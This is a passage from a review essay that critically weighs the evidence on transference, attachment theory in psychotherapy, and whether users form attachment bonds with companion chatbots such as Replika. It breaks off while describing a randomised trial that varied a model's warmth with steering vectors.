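| Functioning, with transference work | 61.1 | 66.9 | 71.0 |
| Functioning, without | 61.2 | 66.8 | 68.5 |
| Beck depression score, with transference work | 28.2 | 15.5 | 8.4 |
| Beck depression score, without | 29.1 | 17.2 | 14.8 |
| Montgomery–Åsberg score, with transference work | 21.7 | 12.8 | 7.1 |
| Montgomery–Åsberg score, without | 24.1 | 11.9 | 12.3 |

Improvement in functioning did not differ significantly between the groups, either during treatment or in the following year, but depression fell faster with transference work. From the twelfth week to the one-year follow-up, Beck depression scores fell by 1.74 points every ten weeks with transference work and by 0.83 points without it. Over the whole period, the difference adds up to about 6.4 points, which would matter to a patient. Most of this difference appeared after treatment had ended.

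This result is tentative for several reasons. The researchers had hoped for 100 patients, and with 69 the trial had only a 61% chance of detecting a moderate effect on functioning, so it could easily have missed a real benefit there. They chose to split the depression analysis at week 12 after looking at graphs of the data. Before week 12, depression had fallen slightly faster in the group without transference work, though not significantly. A year after treatment, between 43 and 46 of the 69 patients provided scores, depending on the measure. A simple comparison of the groups at that point was significant on the Montgomery–Åsberg scale (p = .03) but not on the Beck inventory (p = .07). Ulberg and colleagues conclude that exploring the relationship with the therapist amplifies the effect of therapy on depression. A safer conclusion is that it may do so, and that another trial should make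 depression its main outcome.

Therapists who do "transference work" with teenagers may also do little that Freud would have recognised. *Transference interventions in psychodynamic psychotherapy for adolescent depression* examined what therapists said in such sessions. They mostly asked open questions about what the young person thought and felt about the therapist and the therapy, and kept to everyday life in the present. A therapist might ask a silent boy whether he found the last session annoying, without suggesting that he was treating her like his mother. If such questions help with depression, it may be because the boy practises telling someone what bothers him, whether or not he is repeating an old relationship.

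### Trials of transference-focused psychotherapy

Transference-focused psychotherapy is a treatment for borderline personality disorder, which involves unstable relationships, moods and self-image. It combines interpretation with frequent sessions, an explicit agreement at the start about how treatment will proceed, and rules for dealing with dangerous behaviour. Comparing it with another therapy doesn't isolate the effect of interpretation, because any of these may be responsible for a difference.

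The Norwegian researchers instead chose a dismantling design, which Ulberg, Hersoug and Høglend (2012) explain in *Treatment of adolescents with depression*. Both groups receive the same therapy except for one component. If the patients' expectations, their relationships with the therapists and the quality of the work are otherwise equal, a difference in outcome is good evidence about that component. A trial that compares whole therapies cannot show which part of a therapy helped. *Exploration of the Patient-Therapist Relationship in Psychotherapy* reports that "transference-based treatments" had large average advantages for relationships and personality functioning, but to the extent that this average includes whole treatments, it provides little evidence about interpretation itself.

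Even a dismantling trial tests a technique, not the concept behind it. Clients might repeat old patterns with their therapists without benefiting from interpretations, or they might benefit from discussing the therapist when no old pattern is involved. A successful trial of transference-focused psychotherapy therefore cannot show that chatbot users' feelings come from earlier relationships.

### Can someone have transference to a chatbot?

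Psychoanalysts disagree about whether a user's feelings toward a chatbot count as transference. Novák describes two positions in *Not Therapists, But Therapy*. Some analysts think transference depends only on the user, so anger at a chatbot, dependence on it, or a feeling that it listens better than a therapist all count, even if in an altered form. Others think transference needs a human partner with an unconscious mind. Without one, they argue, the feelings stay within the user and nobody can help to work through them.

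*Beyond humanism* leans towards the first position. It treats transference as a reason people credit chatbots with human understanding, and suggests this explains more than saying the chatbot deceived them. Rabeyron (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and psychoanalysis*, adds a reason why chatbots may attract transference especially easily. The French analyst Jacques Lacan thought patients see their analyst as a "subject supposed to know", someone who already has the answer to what troubles them. A program that seems to know something about every topic fits that role well, perhaps better than an analyst does.

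Many clinicians hold the second position. In *Generative artificial intelligence in psychotherapy*, a survey of mental health professionals in several countries, psychodynamic practitioners insisted that transference and countertransference require a human therapist. Rabeyron also expects transference to be among the hardest parts of analysis to reproduce, because analysts use their own feelings about a patient to understand what the patient is doing.

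In *Questioning Artificial Intelligence in Psychoanalysis*, an essay published by the American Psychoanalytic Association, a computer scientist who became a psychoanalyst argues that a machine with no personality, past or inner life could only simulate the analyst's position in the transference. The author can imagine programs that detect slips of the tongue and judge how long to stay silent, but thinks the user's transference to such a machine would become mere role-play. A program with a steady personality and an invented biography might let transference develop for a while, but the user would keep remembering that it has never suffered or lost anyone, and would alternate between involvement and withdrawal. If this is right, users' feelings towards a chatbot with a steady persona should fluctuate more than clients' feelings towards a therapist. Researchers could test this by asking both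 groups about their feelings every week.

One side often asks whether users carry old feelings into conversations with chatbots, while the other asks whether a chatbot can help them do anything about those feelings. On the first question, Andersen's experiments support the analysts who explain transference by the user alone. Participants filled gaps in a written description of a stranger next door with memories of someone they knew. They did not need to meet the stranger, whose unconscious mind therefore had no part in the effect. But they believed they were reading about a real person. It remains to be tested whether the effect survives when people know they are dealing with software, and an experiment like Andersen's could test this with chatbots.

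The case for a human partner is stronger when the question is whether a chatbot can help, but it is also untested. A program could easily ask how a user feels about their conversations, and might detect that she describes the program in the same words she uses for her father. It would have more trouble with one technique from the Norwegian trial, in which therapists asked patients what they thought the therapist felt about them. A patient who is sure she bores her therapist can learn that he was worried about her, but it isn't clear what would make a user's guess about a chatbot's feelings right or wrong.

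Psychoanalysts have so far argued mainly from theory and single cases. The analyst Frankfeldt compared ChatGPT's advice with an admired intervention by an experienced analyst, a comparison Novák criticises. The experienced analyst had already solved the patient's problem by the time ChatGPT received it, and Frankfeldt had said beforehand that a true comparison was impossible. Novák's own evidence is a conversation with Claude, a general assistant, which seemed at different moments like a scolding conscience and a sympathetic listener. This shows how one psychologist experienced a chatbot, but not whether either impression came from an earlier relationship.

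### Has anyone measured transference to a chatbot?

No published study appears to have measured transference toward a chatbot. To do so, researchers would have to record information about a user's earlier relationships and show that it predicts that user's responses to a chatbot better than it predicts other users' responses. The closest studies each omit part of this.

*Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (Kuch, van Lier and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people carry their impression of someone's personality over to a character with that person's voice. Participants first rated, from memory, a person they knew. They then watched an animated character speak the same sentences in a copy of that person's voice and in a copy of a stranger's. If impressions carried over, ratings of the character should have been closer to ratings of the real person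 when the character had the familiar voice.

In the first study, 17 students heard their lecturer's voice for about 14 seconds. Their ratings moved closer to those of the lecturer on likability and agreeableness, but not on competence or the other four personality traits. The second study used the voices of two social media personalities and 65 people who followed them. Neither earlier effect reappeared. The only effect was a small one on extraversion, where ratings were on average 1.02 points from the real person with the familiar voice and 1.19 with the unfamiliar one. Kuch and colleagues tested eight outcomes in this study without correcting for the number of tests. If the tests were independent and there were no real effects, the chance of at least one reaching significance would be 1 − .95⁸, or about 34%.

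These results count against the idea that any reminder of a person brings back the whole relationship. Many participants recognised the voice, and several said that it did not fit the character or that the animation looked stiff. Obvious resemblance may make people compare the copy with the original, whereas the women who looked at blended faces often noticed no resemblance. But the study is a weak test of transference, because a lecturer is seldom a significant other and nobody had a conversation with the character. A companion chatbot that talked like a user's former partner for months might have a much stronger effect.

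*How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) followed people who already had an AI companion as they talked with a new general-purpose chatbot over time. Their view of their own companion strongly predicted their view of the new chatbot. This may be transference from one AI to another, or it may equally be that some people feel warmly about all chatbots or rate everything highly. Andersen's experiments ruled out such general tendencies by including a comparison with other participants' significant others. Researchers could make a similar comparison here by giving the new chatbot traits of either the user's own companion or someone else's.

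In *Techno-emotional projection in human–GenAI relationships*, Saracini, Cornejo-Plaza and Cippitani suggest that emotionally vulnerable users project their needs onto a responsive technology, that its replies strengthen their expectations, and that repetition eventually produces what they call a "synthetic attachment". The paper offers no new data for this. It draws on Andersen and Chen's theory, but their experiments concern memories of particular people and do not show that unmet needs lead people to treat a program as a person. A lonely user may become fond of a chatbot that doesn't remind him of anyone. To support the proposal, a study would have to measure vulnerability first, then expectations, then attachment, and find that each predicts the next.

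### The transitional object, mirroring and containment

Psychoanalytic writers also apply three ideas from theories of infant development to chatbots. Researchers have studied these ideas much less than transference.

The British paediatrician and analyst Donald Winnicott used the term "transitional object" for the blanket or teddy bear that comforts a small child when the mother is away. The child treats it as something between a part of himself and a separate thing, and sensible parents don't ask him which it is. Rabeyron thinks a chatbot can open up a similar space for play, in which the user has the illusion of meeting someone else. He notes that people can also play alone through painting and music. In *Between echo and presence*, Schimmenti and Costanzo (2026) describe chatbots as provisional companions with which people can reflect and rehearse ways of relating, but warn that they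 may also bring dependence and reinforce feelings users have not dealt with.

The comparison is appealing but inexact, because a teddy bear does not reply and no company can update it overnight. Winnicott also thought that a healthy child gradually loses interest in the transitional object without mourning it. If a companion chatbot worked this way, lonely users should need it less as their other relationships improved, and should hardly miss it once they stopped using it. Schimmenti and Costanzo's account allows for both growth and dependence, so it does not yet predict which users will outgrow a chatbot.

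The psychoanalyst Heinz Kohut used "mirroring" to mean the delight with which parents respond to a child, which he thought the child needs to develop self-esteem. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) reports that chatbots' replies matched the user's main emotion far more often than expected by chance. Replies were also more emotional when the user's message was strongly emotional. But the chatbots expressed less anger and disgust than the users did, and more joy and optimism. Matching emotions in this way is not mirroring in Kohut's sense, because a sad reply to a sad message need not make anybody feel valued. The analysis also did not measure self-esteem.

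Kohut also held that children become able to value themselves because their parents' attention sometimes fails in small, bearable ways. Novák worries that constant affirmation from chatbots could feed a "false digital self". One testable version of this worry is that users of a very affirming chatbot come to feel better about themselves while using it, but take criticism from other people harder than users of a chatbot that sometimes disagrees.

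The British analyst Wilfred Bion introduced the term "containment" to describe how a mother takes in a screaming baby's terror, makes sense of it and responds so that the baby can bear it. He called the process of turning raw experience into something a person can think about "alpha function". Novák felt contained during the conversation with Claude, but adds that the program had neither metabolised anything nor had feelings of its own in response. Rabeyron wonders whether a future system could have some equivalent of the dreamy, receptive state that Bion considered necessary for containment.

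Whether a chatbot can contain a user's distress depends on how containment is defined. If it requires someone else to feel and digest the distress, a user's report of relief cannot show that this happened, just as it cannot show that Rogers's therapist felt empathy. If it means only that a frightened person calms down and can then think about what frightened her, researchers could look for it in chatbot users. They would need to check whether she can later do this without the chatbot, because Bion expected the child to eventually take over the mother's function.

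## How strong is the evidence for attachment theory in psychotherapy?

Bowlby, Winnicott and Bion all wanted to explain how a parent's presence helps a frightened child. Bowlby described the process as behaviour that an observer can record, and attachment theory has since produced far more research than Winnicott's transitional object or Bion's containment. Clients with a secure attachment style tend to finish psychotherapy somewhat better off than other clients, but this research doesn't show that becoming more secure makes people recover. There is much less evidence about the bond between a client and a particular therapist.

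### From the playroom to the consulting room

Bowlby thought infants have an attachment system that turns on when they are afraid, hurt or tired and turns off when a protective adult is near. Once the child feels safe, he can go back to exploring. Repeated experience also teaches him what to expect when he wants comfort, expectations Bowlby called "internal working models". A boy whose mother usually comes when he cries learns that people will help him. If she comes only sometimes, he may learn to cry louder and keep an eye on her.

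Ainsworth studied such differences with a playroom procedure she called the Strange Situation. She paid particular attention to the mother's return, because an infant's crying when his mother leaves does not show whether she can comfort him. When the mother comes back, secure infants typically greet her, calm down if they were upset, and return to the toys. Avoidant infants turn away from her or ignore her, and anxious-resistant infants want to be picked up but stay angry and cannot settle. Levy, Ellison and colleagues (2011), in *Attachment Style*, report that Ainsworth found 63% of the mother-infant pairs secure, 21% avoidant and 16% anxious-resistant.

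Bowlby applied the theory to treatment in his 1988 book *A Secure Base*. According to *Enhancing the "Broaden and Build" Cycle of Attachment Security in Adulthood*, he thought clients usually arrive in distress, which activates their attachment system, and that they see the therapist as a "stronger and wiser" person who can help. A responsive therapist makes them feel safe enough to look at painful experiences and revise their working models. For example, a woman who expects people to lose patience with her may change her mind after months with a therapist who doesn't.

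### The four marks of a bond

People can have an attachment style without having a bond. Someone can score high on attachment anxiety without being attached to anyone, and a person with a secure style may have a bond with her sister but not with her dentist.

Researchers could look for signs of each of the four marks of an attachment bond in therapy, but these signs are easy to mistake for something more ordinary.

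| Mark | A sign in therapy | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking closeness | The client tries to stay in touch with this therapist between sessions | She attends every session because a court ordered it |
| Turning to the figure in distress (safe haven) | After bad news she wants this therapist in particular, and calms down after they speak | She rings whichever helpline answers first |
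| Exploring from safety (secure base) | She faces memories or situations she used to avoid when she knows the therapist is available | She talks freely about herself to everyone |
| Distress at separation | The therapist's holiday upsets her even though a good colleague is standing in | She is annoyed at losing a convenient appointment |

Mallinckrodt (2015), in *Attachment Theory and the Psychotherapy Relationship*, adds a fifth feature, that the client sees the therapist as stronger and wiser. He notes that many therapies don't produce all five, because some are too short, some make little use of the relationship, and some clients find it hard to get close to anyone. So a client can do well in eight sessions of phobia treatment without becoming attached to the therapist.

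### Interviews and questionnaires

Researchers measure adult attachment through interviews and self-reports. Shaver, Belsky and Brennan (2000), in *The adult attachment interview and self-reports of romantic attachment*, trace both methods back to Bowlby and Ainsworth, but the two cover different topics.

The Adult Attachment Interview (AAI), which Mary Main and her colleagues developed in the 1980s, takes about an hour. The interviewer asks about childhood relationships, and trained coders judge how the person talks about them. Someone who speaks openly and consistently about a miserable childhood can count as secure. Someone who calls his mother "wonderful" but cannot remember her ever comforting him is more likely to count as dismissing, the adult counterpart of avoidant. Adults who remain angrily or anxiously caught up in these relationships count as preoccupied. In addition to one of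 these main categories, coders can class a person as unresolved about a trauma or loss.

Main's team built the interview to predict both infants' attachment in the Strange Situation and their parents' responsiveness, as van IJzendoorn (1995) explains in *Adult Attachment Representations, Parental Responsiveness, and Infant Attachment*. Levy and colleagues cite several studies in which the interview did predict infants' attachment.

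The self-report tradition began in 1987, when Cindy Hazan and Phillip Shaver proposed that romantic love is an attachment process and turned Ainsworth's three patterns into a short questionnaire. Shaver and others later analysed items from many such questionnaires together and found that two dimensions, anxiety and avoidance, underlay most of them. Their Experiences in Close Relationships scale (ECR) measures these two dimensions, and low scores on both indicate security.

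Attachment security as measured by the Adult Attachment Interview is only weakly related to attachment style as measured by questionnaires. *The Adult Attachment Interview and self-reports of attachment style* (2007) combined earlier studies with a total of 961 participants and found an average correlation of .09, which means the two measures share less than 1% of their variance. If each method divided people into a secure half and an insecure half, they would classify about 54.5% of people the same way, compared with 50% by chance. A finding about people who are "insecure" on a questionnaire therefore can't be assumed to hold for people who are "insecure" on the interview.

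### Does attachment style predict how therapy goes?

Therapists often recognise these styles in their clients. Levy and colleagues describe a woman classed as dismissing who announced at a morning session that she was getting married that afternoon. Her therapist knew she was engaged, but the woman had not mentioned the wedding plans for months. In one study, preoccupied clients followed treatment plans no better than dismissing clients, although they can seem easier to treat because they talk readily about their relationships.

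Levy and colleagues combined 14 studies, with 1,467 clients in 19 groups, to find out whether differences in attachment affect the results of therapy. Most of the studies measured attachment with questionnaires before therapy.

| Attachment before therapy | Correlation with a good outcome | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Security | .18 | 3% |
| Anxiety | −.22 | 5% |
| Avoidance | −.01 | 0% |

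Levy and colleagues conclude that attachment style contributes "almost as much variance" to outcome as the alliance does. That is generous, because the alliance's correlation of .278 corresponds to about 8% of the variance in outcome. They also raised their estimates to correct for imperfect measurement, dividing each correlation by the correlation between the study's attachment measure and the Experiences in Close Relationships scale (ECR). An observed correlation of .16 from a measure that correlated .80 with the ECR would become .20. This is a reasonable way to estimate the effect of the underlying trait, but a therapist using one of those questionnaires would get a weaker prediction.

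More seriously, the analysis could not adjust for how severe clients' symptoms were before treatment. Suppose attachment anxiety correlates .35 with symptoms at the start, and symptoms at the start correlate .60 with symptoms at the end. Even if anxious clients improved as much as everyone else, attachment anxiety would then correlate .35 × .60 = .21 with symptoms at the end. This is nearly all of the observed correlation. Levy and colleagues acknowledge the problem and point to several studies that did adjust for earlier functioning and still found that secure clients did better.

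A larger update, *Adult attachment as a predictor and moderator of psychotherapy outcome* (2018), covered 36 studies with 3,158 patients. Clients who were securely attached before therapy again had better outcomes than insecure clients. The update also found preliminary signs that insecure clients do better in therapies that focus on close relationships. However, Norcross and Wampold (2019), in *Relationships and Responsiveness in the Psychological Treatment of Trauma*, report that there was too little research to judge whether adapting therapy to attachment style works. They report stronger evidence for adapting therapy to a client's culture or preferences, which has shown a benefit in mostly randomised trials.

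Insecurely attached clients tend to form slightly weaker alliances with their therapists. Diener and Monroe (2011), in *The Relationship Between Adult Attachment Style and Therapeutic Alliance in Individual Psychotherapy*, found a correlation of .17 between attachment security and alliance in 17 samples with 886 clients. *An updated meta-analysis of the relation between adult attachment style* (2024) found correlations with alliance of −.09 for attachment anxiety and −.13 for avoidance, each from 33 studies. Clients rated both their attachment and the alliance, so a general tendency to answer negatively could explain part of these small correlations.

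Levy and colleagues suggest that secure clients may do better because they form better alliances. The figures imply that this effect is small at most. If the alliance were the only link between security and outcome, their correlation would be about .17 × .278 = .05, far below the .18 that Levy and colleagues found. For attachment anxiety, the same calculation with the 2024 figure gives −.09 × .278, or about −.03, compared with −.22. Most of the link must have other causes, perhaps how ill the clients were or what happens in their lives outside therapy.

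### Does becoming more secure make clients better?

Clients often become more secure during therapy, but researchers have not shown that this change improves their symptoms. *Get secure soon* describes a review of 14 studies, most of which found more security and less attachment anxiety after treatment. Results for avoidance were less clear. *Psychotherapy and changes in adult attachment* (Kussman, 2025) covers 39 studies, most of which reported shifts towards security, with the clearest changes in longer treatments. However, Kussman included only studies with statistically significant findings. If researchers ran 100 studies of treatments that had no effect on attachment, about five would find a significant change by chance, and a review with that rule would include only those five.

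A client could also become more secure because they met a kind partner during therapy, so studies with a comparison group are more informative. *Get secure soon* describes one where women with post-traumatic stress disorder after childhood abuse received 16 weeks of either skills training or prolonged exposure, in which they repeatedly confronted their memories. After treatment, the exposure group had lower scores for unresolved attachment on the AAI. This suggests that the kind of treatment can affect attachment, but it doesn't show whether the change in attachment helped the women recover.

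To show that more secure attachment causes patients to improve, researchers have to show that attachment changes before symptoms do. *Explicit and implicit attachment and the outcomes of acceptance and commitment therapy* followed 67 people who received one of two treatments for depression, and found that those whose attachment anxiety and avoidance fell more also had better outcomes. But attachment insecurity and depression fell over the same period. A man who is no longer depressed may stop worrying that his wife will leave him, so recovery could equally have produced the change in attachment. The evidence supports no more than the 2018 meta-analysis's statement that gains in security "may coincide" with better results.

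### Attachment to the therapist

Mallinckrodt and two colleagues published the Client Attachment to Therapist Scale (CATS) in 1995 to study the tie between client and therapist directly. They derived it from the answers of just over 130 clients, a small sample for working out the structure of a new questionnaire. Clients score high on the Secure subscale if they find the therapist responsive and comforting, on Avoidant if they hold back and distrust the therapist, and on Preoccupied if they long for more contact than therapy allows.

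A meta-analysis of studies that used the scale found that clients who were secure in other relationships tended to be secure with their therapists after three to six sessions. But clients with high attachment anxiety did not simply become preoccupied with their therapists, nor did those high in avoidance simply become avoidant. This is direct evidence that researchers cannot infer a person's attachment to one figure from that person's general attachment style.

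Bowlby's idea of a secure base has some support. Mallinckrodt cites two studies in which clients who were securely attached to their therapists explored their experiences more deeply during sessions. He warns that some clients appear secure when they are clinging to the therapist or keeping the relationship superficial, which he calls "pseudo-secure" attachment.

It is still uncertain whether a preoccupied tie to the therapist leads to worse results. The correlation of −.22 between attachment anxiety and outcome does not settle this, because it concerns clients' attachment style before they met the therapist. *The relationship between attachment needs, earned secure therapeutic attachment and outcome* (2024), a study of 330 clients and 44 therapists, provides the closest evidence. When the researchers statistically removed the anxious features of the tie, clients with a more secure tie had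 a larger fall in interpersonal problems. When they removed the avoidant features instead, clients with a stronger tie had a smaller increase in comfort with independence during therapy.

These results fit the suspicion that closeness mixed with clinging is less helpful than closeness without it. They don't show that a preoccupied client gets worse. Simply Psychology's *Therapeutic Attachment and Outcome In Adult Psychotherapy* notes that the data did not support the full sequence of steps the researchers had predicted, and that they did not measure outcome repeatedly, so they could not see whether a change in the tie came before a change in interpersonal problems.

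Mallinckrodt and a colleague interviewed 12 experienced therapists, who didn't treat strong dependence as a failure in itself. With clingy clients, they gradually increased the emotional distance as far as the client could tolerate the frustration. With distant clients, they gradually reduced it. On this view, a client who relies heavily on the therapist in the second month may be doing well, but one who relies just as heavily in the second year and has become no bolder elsewhere probably isn't. A single score for the strength of the bond would not distinguish these two clients.

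### Criticisms and replies

Critics often argue that attachment in infancy poorly predicts attachment in adulthood. Long-term studies have found only modest stability. Even a correlation of .30 would leave 91% of the variation between adults unexplained by their behavior at age one. Defenders reply that Bowlby expected working models to change with experience. *Analyzing Stability and Change in Dyadic Attachment* is consistent with this view. It found that young adults' attachment to their parents changed as experiences accumulated, while the parents' own attachment was more stable.

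The reply is fair, but it is open to Popper's objection unless defenders say beforehand which experiences will make people more or less secure. The criticism matters less for predictions about adults, because a questionnaire completed today may predict what someone does next month, whatever part childhood played in their answers. It does undermine the claim that an adult is anxious in relationships because of what his mother did when he was a year old.

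Critics also argue that attachment anxiety is largely neuroticism, the general tendency to feel worried, sad and tense, under another name. Researchers can check how much of a correlation survives after they allow for neuroticism:

r(xy·n) = (r(xy) − r(xn) × r(yn)) / √((1 − r(xn)²) × (1 − r(yn)²)),

where x is attachment anxiety, y is outcome and n is neuroticism. Suppose attachment anxiety correlates .45 with neuroticism, and neuroticism correlates −.30 with outcome. The correlation of −.22 between attachment anxiety and outcome would shrink to about −.10, or 1% of the variance. Levy and colleagues did not make this adjustment, so the −.22 may reflect neuroticism as well as attachment.

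Interview studies partly answer this objection. In *Adult attachment representations and depressive symptoms*, preoccupied adults had more depressive symptoms than secure adults (d = 0.48), while dismissing adults did not clearly differ from them (d = 0.09). Coders assign these categories from interviews, so the link does not depend on gloomy people rating themselves poorly on two questionnaires. But a neurotic person may also sound preoccupied when she talks about her parents. The overlap between neuroticism and attachment style is much less of a problem for research on bonds, because neuroticism does not explain why a frightened person wants one particular person and gets no comfort from another.

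The reliance on self-report is another problem, because a man who has learned to ignore his need for other people may sincerely report that closeness doesn't trouble him. Indirect measures have not clearly done better. In the study of 67 depressed patients, self-reported avoidance predicted the change in symptoms, but neither of two implicit measures, which are meant to capture feelings people don't report, predicted anything. Self-report answers may also mean different things in different cultures. Mallinckrodt reports that the ECR seems to overestimate insecurity among Taiwanese people, because couples there express affection and support differently.

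### God, pets and blankets

Bowlby first applied attachment theory to children and the parents who look after them. Hsieh and Oh (2024), in *Users' Attachment Styles and ChatGPT Interaction*, cite research in which people found psychological security in deities, pets, material possessions, blankets and stuffed dolls. They conclude from this that non-human sources can act as a secure base, a role researchers once thought only people could fill.

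Feeling comforted is weaker evidence of a bond than showing all four marks of one, and the marks apply differently to each of these figures. A religious woman may pray when she is frightened, take a risk because she believes God is with her, and feel desolate when God seems absent. God is also stronger and wiser than she is, as Bowlby's theory requires. But researchers can't observe whether she is near to God, so they have to rely on what she reports.

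Closeness and separation are easy to observe between a dog and its owner, and the owner may well go to the dog for comfort after a bad day. But she also feeds and protects it, which puts her in the parent's position. When the dog dies, she may grieve for a source of safety, for a creature in her care, or for both. To tell these apart, researchers would need to know whether having the dog nearby had made her calmer under stress or more willing to try difficult things.

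A blanket gives no response. Researchers could test whether a child is attached to a particular blanket, rather than simply fond of soft things, by offering an equally soft new one when the child is upset. If only the old blanket helps, the tie is to that particular object. The believer thinks that God hears her, whereas an adult who keeps a childhood blanket knows that it can't hear. If both ties meet the four marks of attachment, a person can become attached to something that doesn't care about them or even seem to.

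## Do people become attached to chatbots, and does attachment predict harm?

Some users treat companion chatbots much like attachment figures. They talk to the chatbot every day, go to it when upset, and grieve when a company changes it. Researchers have documented each behaviour, but mostly in different groups of users, and have seldom checked whether another friendly chatbot would do just as well. The evidence on attachment style is also mixed. In surveys, people high in attachment anxiety report more emotional and more compulsive use of chatbots. In a large trial with students, those high in attachment anxiety gained more from a therapy chatbot than the others did.

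Unlike a childhood blanket, a chatbot answers. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025) point out in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* that users and chatbots can influence each other and talk often, about many things, over long periods, as people in close relationships do. But people also do this with colleagues they aren't attached to. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) proposes a stricter standard for ties to robots. Researchers must first show that a person prefers this particular robot to a matched stranger. They must then show that the robot comforts the person under stress (a safe haven) or helps the person explore when exploring has some downside (a secure base). A study that skips the first step has not tested for either role, however much comfort the robot gives.

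### Closeness, comfort and exploration

Julian De Freitas, who studies AI companions at Harvard Business School, thinks their users already show all four marks of an attachment bond. As evidence that users seek closeness, his *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites interviews with 14 Replika users who talked to the app daily. Some kept it open while they worked, and others talked to it before bed. In a survey, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships, so findings about companions may not apply to general assistants. But the survey measured how close users felt to a chatbot, not whether they sought it out, and talking to one before bed could be a habit, like checking the news.

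There is better evidence that companions give comfort. In experiments that De Freitas describes, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study, texting daily with a companion reduced loneliness less than texting daily with a randomly chosen student, although the two students had met briefly beforehand. These experiments show that people can get comfort from a chatbot that researchers assign them, but not that the chatbot is a safe haven, which is a particular figure someone goes back to. People who are comforted by a chatbot at the first meeting might be comforted just as much by a different one each day.

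De Freitas acknowledges that the evidence for a secure base is the weakest. In a six-week study, students who received a wellness companion felt more connected to their university than those without one. In a survey of 1,060 American teenagers, 18% used companions to practise social interaction. A secure base should have a more specific effect, such as making a shy student willing to speak in a seminar because she knows she can talk to her companion afterwards.

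In *Using attachment theory to conceptualize and measure the experiences in human-AI relationships*, Yang and Oshio (2025) looked for three of the marks of attachment in people's relationships with general assistants such as ChatGPT. In a first pilot study, they asked 56 young Chinese adults who had used AI whether it filled each of six roles that attachment figures usually fill.

| Mark | Role | Chose AI |
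|---|---|---|
| Seeking closeness | Someone they most like spending time with | 13 (23%) |
| Seeking closeness | Someone they don't like being away from | 25 (45%) |
| Safe haven | Someone to be with when upset or down | 11 (20%) |
| Safe haven | Someone to count on for advice | 42 (75%) |
| Secure base | Someone to tell first about a success | 9 (16%) |
| Secure base | Someone they can always count on | 22 (39%) |

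Yang and Oshio counted a mark as present if a participant chose AI for either of its two roles. By this measure, 52% sought closeness to AI, 77% used it as a safe haven and 75% used it as a secure base. Of the 43 people who used AI as a safe haven, 42 had chosen it for advice, which could mean as little as asking ChatGPT how to word a complaint to a landlord. Wanting to be with AI when upset is much closer to what Bowlby meant by a safe haven, and only 11 of the 56 participants reported it.

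If the table is correct, the secure-base figure must be wrong. At most 9 + 22 = 31 people (55%) could count toward it, and only if nobody chose AI for both roles.

### A questionnaire about attachment to AI

In a second pilot study, with 63 people, Yang and Oshio tested 20 statements and kept seven for the Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale (EHARS). Four statements measure anxiety, for example "I often ask AI to show more feeling and affection". The other three measure avoidance, such as discomfort about opening up to AI. In the formal study, 242 of the 265 people recruited gave valid answers. Their average anxiety score was 2.26 out of 7, so most did not want affection from AI. Scores were fairly stable, with a correlation of .69 over one month.

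People who were more anxious about relationships with other people were only slightly more anxious about their relationships with AI (r = .17, or about 3% of the variance). Random error in the two scales can explain only part of this weakness, because correcting for their reliabilities by dividing by √(.69 × .77) raises the correlation to only about .23. For avoidance, the correlation was zero. Researchers who studied clients' attachment to their therapists similarly found that a person's general attachment style poorly predicts their attachment in a particular relationship.

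Yang and Oshio had also expected people who were anxious with AI to use it more often, but the correlation was −.03.

The EHARS doesn't measure whether AI comforts people in distress or helps them explore more boldly, so it cannot show how many people have a bond with AI. Someone with low anxiety and avoidance scores might be securely attached to a chatbot or just use it for spreadsheets. Yang and Oshio warn that it would be hasty to assume that people are attached to AI, partly because AI is always available and cannot decide to leave. But companies can change or withdraw a chatbot, and users' reactions when they do are the main evidence for the fourth mark, distress at separation.

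### When a company changes a chatbot

*Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026) analysed posts on Replika's Reddit forum and found 866 about lost continuity, such as a companion that no longer remembered its user. In December 2020 an update wiped users' history with their companions, in some cases months or years of it, and users responded with grief.

In 2023 Replika's maker removed erotic roleplay without warning. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that users called their companions "lobotomized" and that the share of forum posts about mental health rose from 0.13% to 0.65%. This fivefold increase amounts to about five extra posts per thousand, and some of it may have come from a change in who was posting.

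*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) suggests that the change hurt so much because people judge whether someone is still the same person by deep traits such as memory, personality and morality, so a companion that suddenly refuses intimacy may seem to have become somebody else. If this is right, users cared about a particular companion, since the app still offered a friendly one with the same name. But they had also lost a feature they paid for. The company later restored some erotic roleplay for paying users, according to *AI Gossip* (2025). Surveying those users before and after could have shown whether getting the feature back was enough or they still missed the companion they had known.

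De Freitas and colleagues compared Reddit posts about the Replika change with posts about OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4 with GPT-5 in 2025. Both changes made users angry, but Replika users expressed more sadness and more often wrote that their companion was gone altogether. In both groups, people who wrote about the chatbot as an attachment figure more often showed signs of poor mental health and longing for the old version. This fits attachment theory, but the same people expressed both the attachment and the distress after the loss, and very upset users may have chosen stronger words for both.

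De Freitas and colleagues also asked Replika users to imagine losing their companion, a pet, or a favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant or car. Users expected to mourn the companion more than anything else on the list except the pet, but they did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed by losing it than by losing the other things. If they valued the companion only as a service, its loss should have stood out at least as much for disappointment as for mourning. This is the best evidence that users would lose more than a service, although people often predict their own feelings badly. It doesn't show that the companion had made them feel safe, because people also mourn friends they never turned to for comfort.

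*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) uses attachment theory and research on grief to interpret how users respond when their relationship with a companion chatbot ends, and to propose gentler endings. Designers can reduce users' distress without knowing whether it is strictly separation distress, for example by giving users notice and a way to keep their conversations. The distinction matters to researchers because the attachment explanation predicts which users will suffer most.

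### An experiment with endings

A change at one company affects all its users at once, so researchers cannot tell what would have happened otherwise. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran a randomised trial instead. They asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a version of Llama, an openly available language model, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The versions differed in how hard they tried to build a relationship, for example by joking, claiming feelings and showing interest in the user. The researchers controlled this by adding a fixed pattern v to the model's internal activity h:

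h′ = h + λv,

where λ ran from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (the ordinary model) to +1 (very warm). They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British politics.

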